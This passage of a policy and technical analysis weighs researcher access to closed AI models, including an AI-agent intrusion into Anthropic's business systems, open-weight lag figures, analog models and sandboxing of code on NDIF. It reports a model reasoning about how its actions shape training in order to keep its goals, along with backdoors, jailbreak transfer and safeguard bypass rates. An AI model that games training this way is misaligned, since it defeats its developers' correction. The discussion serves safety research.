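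Hurel and colleagues borrow the three levels but add the weights themselves to AL3, and their risk table puts reading activations and reading weights in the same row. That row has the highest rating for model theft, mainly because someone who can read weights can copy them. A developer who relied on that rating would treat a request for activations like a request for the whole model. Any interface like NDIF depends on distinguishing these two risks.

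Charnock and colleagues think developers could provide AL2 now, and that they can probably manage the remaining risks with interfaces that keep the weights on company servers, confidentiality agreements, audit trails and temporary accounts. This is plausible for AL2, since developers have already supplied most of its parts. The argument for AL3 is weaker because it relies on practice in other industries, where seeing a factory doesn't give an inspector the means to reproduce it. They also suggest that the benefits of wider access may outweigh its drawbacks, because companies already volunteer for outside assessments. But those assessments involved shallow access, so they are weak evidence on whether deep access would be worth the risk.

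### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal business systems, which it was testing under a programme that invites outsiders to look for security flaws. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that the agents entered through other companies' software that Anthropic used for sales, personnel and IT, and that they reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that the agents had accessed a limited set of systems, but said they never reached source code, customers' conversations with Claude or the model weights.

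Anthropic also said that Cathedral had first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). If so, the twelve-hour figure in the headlines leaves out those days of failed attempts. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day.

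Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about how serious the breach was. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security and of not disclosing all its testing, while Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Both companies have an interest in the outcome, Cathedral because it sells security tools. The most useful outside opinion comes from Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, who reviewed Cathedral's draft report at the Washington Post's invitation. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a summary of the Post's reporting by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Stamos thought the researchers had found significant problems, that every company struggles with the risks of connected outside software, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

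The break-in to Anthropic's business systems did not lead to the model, which is encouraging for developers who want to keep their weights. This is what one would expect if Anthropic keeps the two well apart, but it isn't proof, because Cathedral was working under the rules of a disclosure programme and says it held back. A thief who had read the internal messages would have carried on, perhaps by using them to identify and deceive staff with access to the weights.

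The case also supports the argument against adding hosts, but only modestly. A second host would have its own suppliers, and each would be another route for intruders. A small research service probably uses less sales and personnel software than Anthropic, but it also has fewer people watching for intruders.

The intrusion also matters if outsiders work on a developer's systems, because their applications, contracts, meeting notes and early findings would probably sit in business software of the kind Cathedral entered. Hurel and colleagues give evaluation results their highest rating for accidental exposure, because the results can reveal a model's known weaknesses. Keeping the weights with the developer doesn't protect this material, so an access programme would need to store it separately.

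### Who picks the researchers and who watches them

With all these forms of access, as when a developer runs NDIF's software, the company chooses who examines its models and can watch their work. This could do harm even if the company behaves well, because researchers who expect to need access again may avoid topics it dislikes, and nobody else would know about the studies they chose not to propose.

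Supporters of developer-run access answer that other people could decide who gets access. Bucknall and Trager suggest a board that weighs each project's costs and benefits. They describe it as independent of the firm's research activities, which means it could still sit inside the firm. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) goes further and proposes that developers let universities, government or civil society organisations decide. Each organisation would approve its own researchers and answer for any misuse traced to its API keys. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) likewise recommends an access programme with an independent mediator.

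This would deal with favouritism fairly well, provided that developers agreed to it. For those that don't, the safe-harbour proposal suggests published criteria and a right of appeal as a fallback. The proposal was designed mainly for people who test a model's behaviour through prompts. A university might willingly take responsibility for a student who breaks a chatbot's rules, but it would be much more nervous about a project that could, at worst, lose a company its most valuable asset. It might then approve only safe projects by established teams, which would be another form of favouritism.

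Contracts could protect researchers once they have access. Hurel and colleagues recommend safe-harbour terms for research done in good faith, so that a company could not punish people for finding problems. An agreement could also bar the developer from ending a project because of its results, or from delaying publication beyond a fixed period. Even with such terms, Bucknall and Trager accept that researchers who receive confidential details about a model may be unable to publish results that depend on them.

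Surveillance is harder to fix, because security depends on it. To catch someone who is slowly copying a model, the developer needs to log sessions and look for suspicious patterns in the requests, and Hurel and colleagues recommend both. The developer can also see from these logs which hypothesis a team is pursuing and how far it has got. An independent board does not prevent this, since it decides who gets access but does not control the monitoring. One option is to let an outside auditor keep the logs and alert the developer only when something looks like theft. The auditor would need enough technical skill to recognise an attack and enough independence to keep everything else confidential. Another option is confidential computing, which could hide an experiment from the company whose model it runs on.

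Hurel and colleagues instead assign all the technical controls to the developer and want evaluators to report dangerous capabilities to it within a set number of hours. Prompt reporting is sensible when a model turns out to be good at designing weapons, but it also means the developer hears the worst findings first and has time to prepare its response.

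## The case for studying open-weight models instead

A team that downloads an open-weight model can study it without asking for the developer's approval or letting anyone watch its experiments. For example, the Chinese company Z.ai offers the complete weights of its 2026 model GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face, under a licence specific to that model. A licence can restrict what people do with a model, but the developer can't end a project by closing an account or alter the copy a team has saved. Other researchers can therefore load the same weights years later and repeat the experiment.

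Studying open-weight models avoids most of the problems of hosting closed ones. The weights are already public, so nobody has to guard them, and researchers don't need a neutral host or a contract with a company that might dislike their findings. To justify hosting closed models, supporters have to show that open-weight models are too weak, or too different from closed ones, to answer the important questions.

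### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models trail closed ones, using an index that scores models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first date on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

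The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, so these figures show no clear trend.

Most other measurements put the gap somewhat wider. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared models on its own general index. Its *Open-weight models* lists its results on narrower tests, including a cybersecurity comparison by Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, has published its own cybersecurity analysis. The table takes AISI's figure from The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, which adds that the gap had previously been six to ten months.

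| Test | Date | Lag of the best open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| General capability | January–May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Cybersecurity | August 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |

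The four-month average is lenient. Epoch AI re-estimated the scores many times from resampled test results, and counted an open-weight model as matching a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of those estimates. If Epoch AI had required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the lag would have been six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released more than eight months apart.

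Tests with public questions probably also understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4–6 months on public benchmarks but 8–10 months on private ones. Epoch AI thinks a plausible reason is that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to the public tests. These comparisons also leave out any stronger closed models that companies haven't released.

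Still, even ten months is not long for someone studying how capable language models work, since an academic project can easily take a year. The more serious difficulty is that models with equal scores may work differently inside. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index, but different companies trained them, and no outsider can compare their internals.

### Why so many studies used weak models

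A good open-weight model is of little use to researchers who can't run it. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers, in a sample based on a 2024 review by Ferrando and colleagues, and their results suggest that this was a common problem. They measured capability by the MMLU score of the largest open-weight model in each paper. If a model had no recorded score, they estimated one from the nearest models that did. This measure is fairly generous, because a paper that studied one large model and five small ones counts as a study of the large one.

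Even so, secrecy can't explain why 60.6% of the papers since February 2023 used models that scored below 40%. More capable open-weight models were available by then, and researchers could study their internals without special permission.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect, based on which models appear in the papers, that computing and engineering demands were part of the reason. Laboratories with high-end GPUs could study models of up to about 70 billion weights. For larger models, researchers also had to make their experiments work with the software that splits a model across machines and compresses its numbers.

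The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 already scored well above 40% on MMLU in 2024, so a new count would need a harder test to separate strong models from weak ones. The old survey supports NDIF's existing service better than an extension to closed models, because a host that ran large open-weight models would have removed the practical obstacle without holding any secret weights.

That obstacle remains because the best open-weight models are now very large and expensive to host. Amazon's Ergo, for example, has about 1.1 trillion parameters. Researchers who depend on the four language models on NDIF's home page are nearly two years behind, rather than three months.

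### Small open copies of closed models

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, proposed a way to make open-weight models more like particular closed ones. Any company that released a frontier model (one of the most advanced) would also have to publish a small "analog model" with 0.5% to 5% as many parameters. The analog would have a similar architecture, train on the same data with the same objectives, and then learn to imitate the large model, a process called distillation. The company would have one to three months to publish it, under a licence that let anyone study and modify it. Upadhyay and colleagues suggested a voluntary first year, after which regulators could fine companies that didn't comply.

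Upadhyay and colleagues price an 8-billion-parameter analog at $92,759, or about 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model. This estimate is probably too low. If the training data stays the same, computing cost rises roughly in proportion to model size, so an analog with 0.5–5% of the parameters should need roughly 0.5–5% of the computing. They acknowledge this but reply that the analog can share data preparation and other infrastructure with the main training run. Sharing those would not reduce the GPU time, which makes up most of their estimate. On a $100 million training run, the analog would cost $500,000 to $5 million, which a leading developer could still afford.

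The proposal depends much more on whether discoveries in a small model also hold in a large one. Upadhyay and colleagues cite two 2025 experiments with steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

Oozeer and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the proposal, found a vector that suppressed a planted backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, in a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They then used a small neural network to translate the vector for two larger models, with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. In both, the translated vector cut the trigger's success rate from about 100% to below 5%, within two percentage points of the rate with a vector made for that model.

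Lee and colleagues fitted a simpler mathematical translation on 100,000 tokens. They used it to move seven steering vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters into one with 8 billion, where the vectors worked about as well as ones made for that model.

These results are encouraging, but the largest model that received a vector had only 8 billion parameters, and no model was more than eight times as large as the one its vector came from. Under the proposal, the closed model would be 20 to 200 times as large as its analog. Lee and colleagues found that models with up to 70 billion parameters represent tokens in similar ways. That similarity makes transfer across larger differences in size plausible, but it does not show whether a vector would still work.

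The experiments also required access to the larger model's internals, because the last step was to add a vector to its activations. With a closed model, only the developer could take that step. Outsiders could develop a safety method on the analog and give it to the developer, but they would have to rely on the developer to tell them whether it worked.

A third limitation is that the large model may do things that the analog doesn't. Upadhyay and colleagues accept that some behaviours may appear only at large scale, and recommend further testing. Finding no misbehaviour in the analog would therefore be weak evidence that the closed model is safe. The test would be more informative if the analog did misbehave, because the developer would then know what to look for in the larger model.

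Their other main example is Meta's Llama family, which they say more than 60 peer-reviewed studies have used for safety work such as interpretability. That is a good argument for publishing weights, but it isn't evidence about analogs, because Llama was not a scaled-down copy of a secret model.

A faithful analog would also be useful to attackers. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, note that attackers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using the gradients of open-weight models to find harmful prompts, then trying the same prompts on the closed models. An analog trained on the same data as its closed counterpart might well make this easier. Upadhyay and colleagues would require a security evaluation before release, but the analog would be worth studying because of the same resemblance that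 creates the risk.

### What a substitute cannot show

Casper and colleagues mainly argue that auditors need more than a model's inputs and outputs. Bau and Hadfield-Menell are among the 21 authors, so the paper is not independent support for the proposal they made to the US government a year later. The paper does explain what the extra access is for.

An auditor can prove that a model has a fault by prompting it, but can hardly prove that it has none, because there are too many possible prompts to try. Access to gradients lets the auditor search for harmful inputs more efficiently. Access to activations lets the auditor disturb the model's internal state directly and expose weaknesses that are hard to reach through prompts. Fine-tuning can bring back abilities that the developer's safety training only suppressed.

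Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor can prompt the model and collect conversations in which it does or doesn't do this. With access to the model's activations, the auditor can also train a classifier on them to detect whether the user sounded conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't treating the two groups differently.

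The logic is reasonable, but a classifier can fail because it is a poor classifier, and a large model is very likely to represent a user's politics anyway. Finding the information inside the model wouldn't prove that the model uses it to flatter people. The auditor would have to intervene on the activations to show that.

Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box" for access like NDIF's, which lets auditors run any process on a model without being able to copy its weights. In their comparison, it supports all the same tests of the model as full access. They don't insist on a neutral host, and they suggest that auditors could also work at the developer's premises.

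*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more modest demand, treating the ability to send prompts and read the outputs as the minimum for an audit and leaving open when auditors need more. Prompting carries less risk than deeper access, and the results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. But the reason for this minimum is that an audit needs concrete evidence about the specific system being examined. A few hundred prompts to Claude would provide some of that evidence about Claude, but even a complete map of the internals of an open-weight substitute such as Kimi would not.

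The same problem led Bau and colleagues to complain that research on reasoning models had shifted to DeepSeek R1. They blamed OpenAI, which had invented reasoning models and deployed them earlier but gave researchers no access to their internals. They give no count of papers and cite no source, so it is hard to know how lopsided the research was. Their explanation is plausible, though, because outsiders could not do this work on OpenAI's models.

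Their complaint also partly supports studying open-weight models. By their account, early work on reasoning models had already found signs of an internal search process, so an open-weight model was enough to begin studying the question. But studying one couldn't establish whether OpenAI's models search the same way.

Bau and colleagues were also worried about American competitiveness, because Meta was then the only major US company publishing large models. Amazon has since joined it, but Raschka still puts the best American open-weight model about three months behind the best Chinese one.

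Developers can make discoveries inside their own models that nobody else can check. Bau and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess system, from which researchers extracted new concepts and taught them to grandmasters. DeepMind has not published AlphaZero's weights. In 2025, Anthropic traced the internal steps behind some of the answers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is also a closed model. Outsiders can try Anthropic's method on open-weight models, but they can't rerun the original experiments to check whether Anthropic was right about Haiku.

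### What outsiders learned from GLM-5.3

The best recent example of what researchers can do with an open-weight model comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) describe reading transcripts of standard behavioural tests and noticing that the model occasionally reasoned about how its actions might affect later training. In some transcripts, it considered that a bad action now could be reinforced, making similar actions more likely in future. The tests didn't mention training or future models, and Højmark and Newman had not tried to provoke the behaviour.

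They call this "update-aware reasoning" and worry that a model with harmful goals could use it to behave well during training, keep its goals intact and pursue them later. In their examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted.

This is a significant finding, and nobody needed Z.ai's cooperation to make it. However, Højmark and Newman found the behaviour by reading transcripts rather than examining activations, so an evaluator with access to a closed model's reasoning text might also have noticed it. The public weights will be more useful for follow-up work, because any team with enough hardware can repeat the tests, look for activations that accompany this kind of reasoning, and change them to see what happens.

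Researchers can't tell from the weights alone where the behaviour came from. Højmark and Newman guess that it developed during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, as GLM-5.3 came to think more and more about what would earn a reward. To check this, researchers would have to look through the model's outputs from the training run, which the downloaded model doesn't include. They also argue that researchers should study this behaviour throughout training, which would require the developer's help even with an open-weight model.

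Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, also tested GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attacks, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic has an interest in that comparison, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 and check the result for that model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had published its own assessment of the model's hacking ability 12 days earlier.

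Attackers can download GLM-5.3 too, and AISI describes the risk of misuse from releasing the weights of a dangerous model as "persistent and irreversible". Studying the model adds little to that risk, because its weights are already public. But if developers or governments respond to the risk by keeping the most capable models closed, the capability gap between open-weight and proprietary models will widen. A research programme that relies entirely on open-weight models depends on companies continuing to publish them.

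For now, open-weight models are well suited to questions about what is possible and how it works. GLM-5.3 is enough to establish that current training methods can produce update-aware reasoning. Researchers can also use open-weight models to invent and compare new methods. If they find the same mechanism in models from several developers, it probably exists in closed models too. That inference isn't strong enough for a regulator or customer who needs to know whether the version of a particular closed model now on sale has a hidden ability or habitually reasons about its own training.

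Outsiders can test some predictions through the closed model's ordinary interface. If an attack designed on an open-weight model also works on the closed one, the two share a weakness. If it fails, the closed model may lack the weakness, or a filter may have blocked the attack before it reached the model. Someone has to look inside the closed model to find out which.

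## Running researchers' code next to secret weights

When outside researchers examine a closed model through a service like NDIF, their code runs on the computers that hold the weights. The code needs access to the model's activations but must not reach the weights, the developer's other files or another team's experiment. In 2024 NDIF's founders argued that their service was safe to share because researchers sent it a description of operations instead of a program. nnsight has since switched to running researchers' Python directly, and much of that argument depended on the older design.

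### Experiments as lists of operations

In Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' published design, the server receives an experiment as an intervention graph, in which getters read values from the model and setters write results back. Each connection runs from a value to an operation that uses it, or from an operation to the value it produces.

The graph also must not contain cycles. Suppose a getter passes the model's value *v* to the researcher's operation *a*′, and a setter passes the researcher's result *v*′ to the model's operation *a*. The graph is valid only if no path leads from *a* back to *v*, or from *v*′ back to *a*′. A researcher can therefore use the value at layer 5 to change layer 16, but can't use the value at layer 20 to change layer 16 in the same pass, because the value at layer 20 depends on layer 16.

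The rule against loops is meant to ensure that the computation has an answer. It also suits a shared service, because each operation runs at most once per pass and the host can therefore estimate the work before starting a job.

A graph is safer to run than ordinary Python because it can contain only a limited set of operations. nnsight covered PyTorch's 217 fundamental tensor operations, which do things like add, multiply and select numbers. An ordinary Python program can also open files, contact other computers and read anything else in its process's memory. A graph made only of arithmetic can't do any of these things, even if its writer is malicious. The host can check every entry against a list of permitted operations and reject the job before any of it runs if an entry isn't on the list.

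Anthropic's Garçon offered no such check, so each user needed a separate copy of the model. Working out everything an arbitrary program might do is very hard, and a careless hook could spoil a colleague's experiment as easily as a hostile hook could. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues presented co-tenancy as the main advantage of their graph over Garçon.

Their argument is sound, but it is based only on the system's design, not on an attempt to attack it. A list of permitted operations is also safe only if every entry is safe. In their report on the Gemini pilot, Trask and colleagues point out that libraries such as PyTorch and Jax mix operations that compute locally with others that use the network, so a host can't safely allow a whole library. The graph alone doesn't keep weights secret either. If a getter may read a weight, saving that weight is an ordinary permitted operation, so the host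 has to forbid it separately.

### Ordinary Python in a worker thread

NNsight's guide for AI coding agents describes the design that replaced the graph in version 0.5. When a researcher opens a trace block, nnsight extracts the code inside, compiles it and runs it in a worker thread, separate from the thread running the model. If the code needs the output of layer 16, the worker thread waits until the model has computed it. A hook then passes the actual numbers to the code, and the model pauses while the code uses or changes them.

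This is much more pleasant to work with. Researchers can use a real activation in an ordinary `if` statement, print its shape to find a mistake, or pass it to a function from another library. In the graph design, activation values did not exist while nnsight was recording the experiment. The change was a reasonable tradeoff for a service that hosts public weights.

Within a single thread, a researcher now has to request layers in the order the model runs them, a rule that replaces the earlier ban on cycles. Asking for layer 5 and then layer 2 causes a deadlock or an error. nnsight detects this problem during the run, whereas it could previously have detected it in the graph. A host that shares one copy of a model needs a time limit so that a stuck job doesn't hold up everyone else.

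The way jobs are sent to the server has also changed. In January 2026, shortly before version 0.6, Fiotto-Kaufman (2026) submitted a change that packs the source code of researchers' functions with cloudpickle, a tool for converting Python objects into bytes. The change lets a laptop running Python 3.10 use a server running 3.11, and lets researchers send their own modules along with a job. An automated reviewer found no security issues, but its summary covers compatibility, compression and error messages, not theft by a user.

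Unpacking such a file can itself run code. NDIF assigns jobs to machines using the open-source software Ray, and Ray's *Security* lists cloudpickle among the ways that people can end up running arbitrary code on a cluster. The host of a secret model would have to inspect a job before unpacking it, or unpack it somewhere isolated.

A worker thread doesn't provide that isolation, because threads in one process share its memory, which here includes the model. The table shows how this affects the safety claims that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues made for the graph, assuming the server adds no restrictions.

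| Claim about the service | With an intervention graph | With Python in a worker thread |
|---|---|---|
| One user's edits don't affect another's | The edits belong to a single run and leave the original computation alone | True of edits made through nnsight, but not of everything Python can do |
| Users can't touch the original parameters | They get a copy, and the graph has no other route to the original | The original is in the same process as the user's code |
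| Users can open only the models they have permission for | Hugging Face checks permission when they download the skeleton | Unchanged |
| Sharing a model is safer than it was with Garçon | The server runs only operations it recognises | The contrast disappears, since both run whatever the user wrote |

### What NDIF documents about its limits

The contrast with Garçon could still hold if NDIF filters researchers' Python or confines it on arrival. NDIF's public documentation doesn't make clear whether it does. The README for NDIF's server software explains how to build, start and test the system, but doesn't mention a sandbox or a list of permitted functions. Its example of a version to install is nnsight 0.3, so it may predate the current design.

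nnsight's guide lists the stages of a remote job, and none of them is a separate stage for checking code, although a check could happen inside one of them. The server's source code is public, so a developer could find out by auditing it, and would have to audit the exact version it planned to run.

NDIF packages its services in Docker containers, and *eDIF* describes the same arrangement for the models on the European service. A container isolates the programs inside it from most of the machine, but if the researcher's code and the model share a container, it protects the machine and not the weights. The European service also runs jobs in the order they arrive, which makes two experiments less likely to interfere with each other at the same moment, though a job could still inherit a process that the previous one altered.

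None of this is alarming when the weights are public. Someone who abused the service could disrupt it or perhaps see another team's work, but would gain nothing by taking the model. A developer with secret weights couldn't accept undocumented restrictions, because a single failure could leak the whole model.

### Features that suit open weights

Several of NDIF's conveniences depend on the model being public, most obviously the readable copy of the weights. If experiments could not read the weights, researchers could not analyse weight matrices directly, and they would need a new interface to edit particular weights.

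A less drastic option is to let researchers use a component without seeing inside it. The logit lens, a common interpretability method, already works this way. It runs an early layer's activations directly through the model's final steps to find out which token the model would have predicted at that point. In nnsight, the researcher calls those final steps like any other function and never needs their weights. Adapters also fit this arrangement, because the added weights belong to the researcher. The remaining risk is that a component's outputs on carefully chosen inputs could reveal something about its weights.

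The downloaded skeleton is harder to deal with. A researcher can print it to see every component of the model, and nnsight's `.source` feature displays the code each component runs, with a name for each operation. A developer might want to keep both the list of components and the code private. nnsight already lets users rename components, so a host could publish a simplified skeleton with neutral labels such as "layer 16" and keep the real code on the server.

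That would hide how the parts work but not how big they are. Anyone who receives a whole activation from Llama-3.1-8B can count 4,096 numbers in it, and anyone who can choose a layer can find out that there are 32. To conceal a closed model's dimensions, the host would have to return only summaries and tell researchers much less about where they were intervening. Many developers would probably decide that hiding the dimensions wasn't worth limiting researchers that much.

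The 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, described in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues), left the model's architecture fully visible. This exposed no secrets because the model was GPT-2, whose architecture is already public. The paper suggests using nnsight to hide the architecture in future, since a researcher can describe an experiment in it without holding the model. The idea is promising, but nnsight currently gives researchers the architecture, and that would have to change first.

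Ray was not built to separate users who distrust one another. According to its security page, "Ray faithfully executes code that is passed to it", whether the code is an experiment or an attack, and it isn't designed to isolate jobs that share a cluster. Its developers advise people who need isolation to use separate clusters on a controlled network. Ray has supported access tokens since version 2.52, but the developers regard them as extra protection, not a substitute for network controls.

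NDIF's users submit jobs through the web server, not directly to Ray. This protects Ray's own controls from strangers if NDIF has configured the network properly, but it doesn't help once a researcher's code is running inside one of Ray's worker processes.

Some smaller features would also need attention. nnsight returns anything the researcher's code prints, so printed text would have to count as exported data. A comparison tool shows users which software packages the server has installed, which is useful for debugging but also for planning an attack. The automated summary of the January 2026 change also describes a streaming mode, in which the researcher's machine runs part of an experiment and sends values back during the job. A closed-model host would have to monitor that exchange or switch it off.

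nnsight lets a researcher combine prompts in a batch and write code that reads the activations for the whole batch. This is useful when all the prompts belong to the same person. If a host combined prompts from different teams in one forward pass, it would have to give each team access only to the activations from its own prompts, and enforce that limit outside the researchers' code.

### Choosing how to confine the code

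A host could restrict what code researchers can write, isolate the code when it runs, or have people check each job. The options below protect against different threats, so the most secure arrangement against one threat may do nothing about another.

| Remedy | What it protects | Experiments it rules out | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph of permitted operations | Weights, files and other users' work, if the list is sound | Those that need free-form Python or outside libraries | Little or none in published tests |
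| Separate sandboxed process | Weights and the host machine, against most code | Those that read weights directly | Copying activations back and forth |
| One model copy per user | Users' work, from one another | None | Time to load each copy |
| Review of every job | Whatever the reviewers notice | Rapid trial and error | About half an hour per job in the 2024 trial |
| Confidential computing | Weights and experiments, from whoever runs the machine | In the pilots so far, anything on a model too large for one GPU | Under 5%, according to the chip maker |

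Going back to graphs would slow execution only slightly. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on a local copy of Llama-3.1-8B with the graph-based nnsight and with three libraries that run ordinary code. nnsight took 0.335 seconds, and the others between 0.332 and 0.352. On Gemma-7B, nnsight was slightly slower than the rest, taking 0.227 seconds compared with 0.208 to 0.222.

Researchers would lose some freedom, though less than one might think. Take the intervention from the introduction to this subject in *OrigaMI*, which adds a "refusal" vector *r* to an activation *h* only if an earlier activation matches a stored pattern. It looks as if it needs an `if` statement, but arithmetic can do the same job:

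*h*′ = *h* + *m* × *r*

Here *m* is 1 if the activation matches and 0 if it doesn't, and a comparison operation can calculate it. The graph performs the same steps either way. A plain graph is poorly suited to a search that continues until it finds something, or to an experiment built on a specialised library. Researchers could run that part of the work on a laptop between passes, if the host let them download the intermediate results.

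Trask and colleagues offer some practical evidence about permitted lists. Their tool for the Gemini pilot, syft-restrict, lets one party hide parts of its code while the enclave confirms that the hidden parts call only approved functions. Google could not use it for everything, because rewriting Gemini's software to rely only on layers from open-source libraries would have been too much work for the project. A research experiment should be far easier to confine than the software that runs a whole model, because some experiments are only a few lines long and researchers can consult the list as they write them.

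A harder problem is finding someone to maintain the graph system, since nnsight no longer uses it. A developer could start from the old open-source code, but its researchers would then use a different tool from everyone else and lose the shared notation that is a large part of NDIF's appeal. nnsight could perhaps keep its present notation and translate a restricted subset of Python into a graph for closed models.

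### A sandbox between the code and the model

A sandbox would let researchers keep writing ordinary Python. The model would run in one process and the researcher's code in another, with a narrow channel between them, so the weights would never enter the memory of the researcher's process. If the code requested an activation from layer 16, for example, the host's software would copy it into the sandbox when the model reached that layer, wait for a reply, and put the altered values back into the model.

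Ray 2.58 and later include an experimental version of the barrier. It uses gVisor, a Google program that runs between the untrusted code and the kernel, the core of the operating system. Code in an ordinary container sends its requests directly to the kernel. gVisor intercepts these requests and handles most of them itself, so an attacker has far fewer ways to attack the kernel. A sandbox starts in tens of milliseconds, and one machine can hold hundreds of them, so this would suit even NDIF's shortest jobs.

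Ray's developers built the sandbox so that AI agents could run their own code without damaging the cluster, not to keep model weights secret. They list mounting model weights inside it as one of its uses, but for a closed model, that would give researchers' code access to the weights. The host would have to leave the weights out of the sandbox and keep network access off. The feature is also still an alpha release, so its interface may change or disappear.

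The channel would add some delay. At two bytes per number, Llama-3.1-8B's activations for 1,000 tokens take up about 8 megabytes per layer, or about 260 megabytes for all 32 layers. Copying 260 megabytes would take less than 0.03 seconds within a machine at 10 gigabytes a second, but more than four seconds over the 60-megabyte-a-second network in the Petals test. A sandbox on the same machine would therefore keep most of NDIF's speed advantage for experiments that read a few layers. However, nobody appears to have published timings for nnsight in this arrangement.

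Gradients would be harder to support. Computing how an output score depends on an activation requires a backward pass through every operation between them, including any the researcher added, so the two processes would have to exchange gradients in reverse order as well as activations in forward order. Heavier jobs, such as training a probe, would also need a GPU on the researcher's side of the barrier, because sharing the model's GPU would weaken the separation.

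A sandbox is probably the best choice for experienced teams whose experiments don't fit a list of permitted operations. It requires the developer to trust a large piece of isolation software, whereas a graph requires trust only in a short list of operations and the program that reads it. Neither limits what an experiment can send back to the researcher.

### Private copies and human reviewers

Giving every user a separate copy of the model, as Anthropic did with Garçon, prevents users from interfering with each other but does nothing to prevent theft, because each user's code still runs next to a full set of weights. The main reason to pay for private copies would be to protect research teams from each other, for instance when two of them are competitors. Researchers would also avoid the queue, though they would first have to wait for the model to load, which took about 24 seconds for a 66-billion-parameter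 model in the earlier tests. The bigger drawback is the hardware required, since ten users need ten times the GPU memory.

People could instead read each experiment before it runs. In the 2024 trial, Trask and colleagues did not restrict the evaluation code, which could import outside packages. They relied on both organisations to review and sign it. With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Computer time, including transferring the model and the data, took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

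This was a first attempt, and the process would presumably go faster with practice. But the test used GPT-2 and had only five questions, and nobody had to find a time when everyone was free. At the same rate, a researcher who tried 20 variations of an experiment in a day would take up nine hours of other people's time. Reviewers also miss problems, particularly in code that calls large outside packages, and they learn what the researcher is investigating.

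If the developer instead approved a class of experiments, such as activation patching, researchers could choose their own prompts, layers and tokens within agreed limits. Software would have to check that each job belonged to that class, so the host would again need something like a permitted-operation graph.

### Encrypting the computation

The remedies so far protect the model from researchers, while confidential computing protects both from whoever operates the machine. It could let a developer place weights with a neutral host that cannot read them, or let researchers work on the developer's computers without revealing their experiments.

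Trask and colleagues describe how this works in their 2026 report:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each processor. The processor uses them to create a signing key, and the manufacturer issues a certificate that lets anyone confirm a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When a protected environment, or enclave, starts up, the chip makes a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave keeps in memory. The key disappears when the enclave stops.
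3. As each piece of software loads, the machine calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the software does. The chip signs the fingerprints in an attestation report.
4. Each party compares the report with the fingerprints of the software it agreed to, and checks that the report includes a random number it has just supplied, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. Only then does it send its weights or its experiment.

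Whoever starts the enclave can switch it off but gets no other privileges. A developer that hosted the enclave could therefore end a project it disliked, but it could not secretly watch the work.

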